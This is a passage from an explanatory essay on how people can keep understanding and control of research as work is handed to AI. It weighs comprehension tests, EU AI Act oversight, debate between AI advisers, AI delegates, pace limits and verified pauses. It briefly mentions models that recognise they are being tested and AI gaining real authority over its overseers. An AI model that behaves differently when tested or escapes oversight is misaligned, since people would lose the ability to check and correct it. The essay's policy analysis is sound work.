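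Suppose instead that the battery laboratory lets AI interpret its results. A new electrolyte lasts longer in the cold, and the AI attributes this to a coating on the electrode. The chemists accept this explanation and publish it. When a rival suggests that an impurity caused the effect, they can only cite the AI's conclusion. Delegating the interpretation therefore fails the first condition. It also fails the second, because the AI has decided what the result means for the laboratory's next programme. The chemists could still ask AI for possible explanations, as long as they made the final judgment and could defend it themselves.

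If AI had written the mathematician's proof, Lean could verify it even if nobody understood it. Heidari and Mohseni want papers to label such a result as verified but not yet understood, and to say when an argument relies on one. People could use the result before anyone understood it, as doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully knowing how they worked. Researchers would try to understand the most important results first, such as those that could do great harm if wrong.

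A named scientist could sign whatever the AI concluded, the same problem as with the director. Heidari and Mohseni try to prevent this by relying on what other people can check. An examiner or reviewer can ask a scientist to defend her view without AI, though nobody can see whether she formed it before consulting AI. Reviewers have little time for this, and it could become a formality if they let AI write the questions and judge the answers.

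Heidari wrote the paper's thesis, outline and first draft without AI, but discloses that the wording of the two-part test originated in Claude's suggestions. By the paper's own standard, this is acceptable if she and Mohseni can defend the test unaided, and the disclosure lets readers ask whether they can.

Heidari and Mohseni accept that money spent on understanding could have paid for new discoveries. They would let researchers skip this work in exceptional emergencies, provided that the people affected or their representatives decided this democratically and openly. Universities and funders could keep the test in use despite competition by examining doctoral students without letting them use AI, rewarding supervision and asking applicants how they will keep control of their projects. AI companies have less reason to apply the test because, as Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge, the norms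 of science do not bind companies in the same way.

### Doing the research jointly

People could also stay involved throughout a project instead of choosing which parts to hand over to AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) describes a process in which participants accept, reject or defer each contribution and record the reason. With such a record, the director could look up why her laboratory had dropped a compound. The paper points to the Virtual Lab, a project that released the records of a human researcher's meetings with a team of AI agents.

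The record could easily become too long for anyone to read. If AI proposed 500 compounds a week, the chemists would probably let it write the reasons too. The paper sensibly allows less documentation when less is at stake, though somebody still has to judge the stakes.

Joint research by people and AI can compete with full automation as long as people improve the results. The physics paper *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026) argues that people still improve them, because ideas that AI agents select by themselves rarely hold up in practice. It says automated research has been most illuminating when it started from a well-posed question in the field. The results on 3-SAT and minimum spanning trees fit this fairly well, since people had posed both problems.

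The advantage of pairing people with AI may not last. In 2005, two amateur chess players with ordinary computers won a tournament in which grandmasters could also use machines. The best chess programs now gain little from a human partner. If the same happens in research, laboratories will need another reason to keep people involved, such as what those people learn, and a funder willing to pay for it.

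### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act does not specify how much they have to understand.

The requirement does not yet apply. The EU has postponed it by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the Act's listed high-risk uses, according to Jordan Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). These uses include hiring, policing and access to essential services. The Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*.

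Even then, Article 14 will do little for the cases that matter most here. The Act as adopted in 2024 exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts military and national security uses, and most research on AI systems before they reach the market. It would therefore not govern Claude's work on its successors, and probably not the battery laboratory. Advice to a minister on a mineral dispute isn't on the list of high-risk uses either.

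Companies will have to pay for design, documentation and training. They could meet the oversight requirement on paper by giving a stop button to someone who has 90 seconds for each decision.

Because the human oversight rule applies to everyone selling in the EU, a company there couldn't undercut its rivals by leaving oversight out. But competition with the rest of the world still had an effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, describes how the amendments came with talk of reducing burdens and protecting Europe's competitiveness. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, so Brussels has "only bought (itself) more time". The EU kept the duty of human oversight unchanged but postponed it before it had applied to anyone.

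### Experts who don't depend on the AI

A government could pay some people to keep doing research and analysis themselves. The minister could then get an answer about the mineral dispute from someone who had not relied on her AI adviser. Fifty experts at $250,000 each would cost $12.5 million a year, a small sum for a national government. To keep their skills, they would have to do real work without AI part of the time, and much of that work would be slower and sometimes worse than AI's.

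A group of experts who give the government a second opinion is easy to cut, because voters seldom see the mistakes that good advice prevented. The US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995, at a cost of around $20 million a year by the end, and closed it to save money. Experts in such a group might also start relying on the same AI as everyone else to keep up, and the government would then be paying for a second opinion that wasn't independent.

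Outside testers of AI systems help keep human direction real. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports solid academic agreement that they can scrutinise companies better when they have deeper access to models and organisations, and that secure facilities can protect trade secrets. Companies have put little of what is possible into practice. Testing an AI system takes different skills from doing the research it has taken over, so a government would need experts in both.

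Heidari and Mohseni also recommend public or open AI models for science, so that a few companies' design choices don't determine which questions are easy to study. This would give researchers more suppliers to choose from, but it would not maintain anyone's research skills.

### Advisers that argue, and delegates that represent

The minister could have two AI systems argue opposite sides and judge between them. Researchers call this method debate. They hope a person can recognise a flaw when an opponent points it out, even if she would never have found it herself. In Anthropic's trial, a second agent arguing for the opposite option would at least have shown the analysts that there was a choice to make.

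Debate costs little and takes minutes, so it should survive competition better than almost any other safeguard. The Singapore Consensus lists better debate methods among its research priorities but warns that they might not work for superhuman systems. Debate could also give only the appearance of a real choice. If both advisers argue about which mine to subsidise, the minister may never hear that she could negotiate instead. She would be safer if she wrote down her own options first, chose advisers from different suppliers and asked each what the other had left out, though both might still overlook the same thing.

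Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people who are absent when decisions are made. A delegate might read a 400-page research funding plan, notice that the plan neglects a disease in its client's family, and object on her behalf. The idea is still mostly a proposal, though running one delegate per citizen might be affordable.

If a citizen's delegate acts for her a thousand times a year and she reviews ten of those actions, she has seen 1% of what it does in her name, which puts her in much the same position as the director. Heidari and Mohseni give a further reason for caution, which would apply even to a perfect delegate. Even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and choosing. They do welcome AI that gathers people's preferences and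 proposes research priorities for them to discuss.

A good AI delegate might ask its clients questions more often than they would like, and they would be tempted to switch to one that asked fewer.

### Limits on pace

None of this works well if people face more decisions than they have time to consider. Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposal by Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The proposal would make American companies wait before using a new model for AI research and would cap the computing power they spend on making AI more capable. No government has imposed either limit. The companies' own pauses in 2026 were short and did little to change delegation to AI.

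A waiting period would weaken the loop in which each model helps to build the next. Suppose researchers working without AI need 12 months to develop a new model. The first model doubles the speed of research, and each later one doubles it again. During the waiting period, the company keeps using its most recent permitted model.

| Model | Ready with no wait | Ready with a three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
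| Second | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Third | Month 9 | Month 10.5 |
| Fourth | Month 10.5 | Month 13.5 |
| Fifth | Month 11.3 | Month 15 |
| Sixth | Month 11.6 | Month 16.5 |

Without the wait, the sixth model arrives about 11 days after the fifth, which is barely enough time to read the test results. The wait extends this to a month and a half. The rule delays the company little at first and most when progress is fastest, which is also when people most need the time and the company would gain most by cheating. Cheating might not be difficult, since the same model can write code for both products and experiments.

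A regulator could monitor computing power more easily, but would have to cap it very tightly to hold the pace steady. If labour and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumes, a tenfold rise in effective labour would make progress on methods 3.2 times as fast with the same computing power. To keep the old pace, the regulator would have to cut the computing power for experiments to a tenth. Companies could also relabel capabilities work as safety research, and the two do overlap.

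Limits in one country leave its companies exposed to rivals elsewhere. The Singapore Consensus estimates that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A leading company might therefore tolerate a three-month wait but could lose its lead if it waited a year.

An international pause could survive competition better than one company's restraint if each side could verify that the other had stopped, because neither could then gain by secretly continuing. The Singapore Consensus describes tools built into chips that could show who is running what, where and how much, without exposing trade secrets. Inspectors could use them to confirm that no large training run was taking place. Engineers still have to make these tools efficient and get them into data centres, which are already full of chips without them.

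A pause in AI training would deprive people of the benefits of faster progress, including medical treatments. It could also become a formality, because monitoring chips can confirm that a training run has stopped but not that anyone has understood the previous one. Companies might spend the pause handing more of their work to the models they already had.

The Singapore Consensus itself does not recommend a pause. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part in writing it, and it treats AI policy as outside its scope. For loss of control, it recommends research on:

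- tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested
- secure access for independent evaluators
- clear red lines for dangerous capabilities and behaviour
- ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI systems
- keeping models' written reasoning honest and readable
- measuring the automation of AI research, and letting authorities know when companies use very powerful models internally.

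On gradual disempowerment, it says only that it is valuable to understand the process and to have informed conversations about keeping meaningful human control over institutions. Most of its priorities would make AI systems more trustworthy or easier to inspect, but few would help people keep the knowledge they need to inspect them.

### Informing people, improving AI's choices or slowing delegation

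| Measure | Main effect | In use by late 2026? | Would it survive competition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Informs people | Partly, at OpenAI and Anthropic | Probably |
| Comprehension audits | Inform people, and slow delegation after a failure | No | Only if compulsory |
| Heidari and Mohseni's test | Informs people and slows some delegation | No, newly proposed | In universities, if funders reward it |
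| Joint research | Informs people | In some projects | While people improve the results |
| Article 14 | Informs people | Not yet in force | Within the EU market |
| Independent experts | Inform people | Partly | Only with steady public funding |
| Competing AI advisers | Make AI's choices more faithful | Anyone can try it | Yes |
| AI delegates | Make AI's choices more faithful | Hardly | Yes |
| Waiting periods and computing caps | Slow delegation | No | Only if rivals face them too |
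| Verified international pause | Slows delegation | No | Yes, if verification works |

Measures that make AI's choices more faithful survive competition most easily. In the model of formal and real authority, these measures raise α, the match between the AI's preferences and the director's, so she gets better results. But she then has even less reason to investigate for herself, and the AI's real authority grows. She would also need some of the measures that inform people, if only to notice when α falls.

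Those measures take time, and competition leaves companies little of it, so the measures depend partly on limits to pace. Such limits would achieve little alone, since a company required to wait three months could spend that time doing nothing. A regulator could shorten the wait for companies whose staff passed a comprehension audit. Companies that wanted to move fastest would then have a reason to keep people who understood the work.
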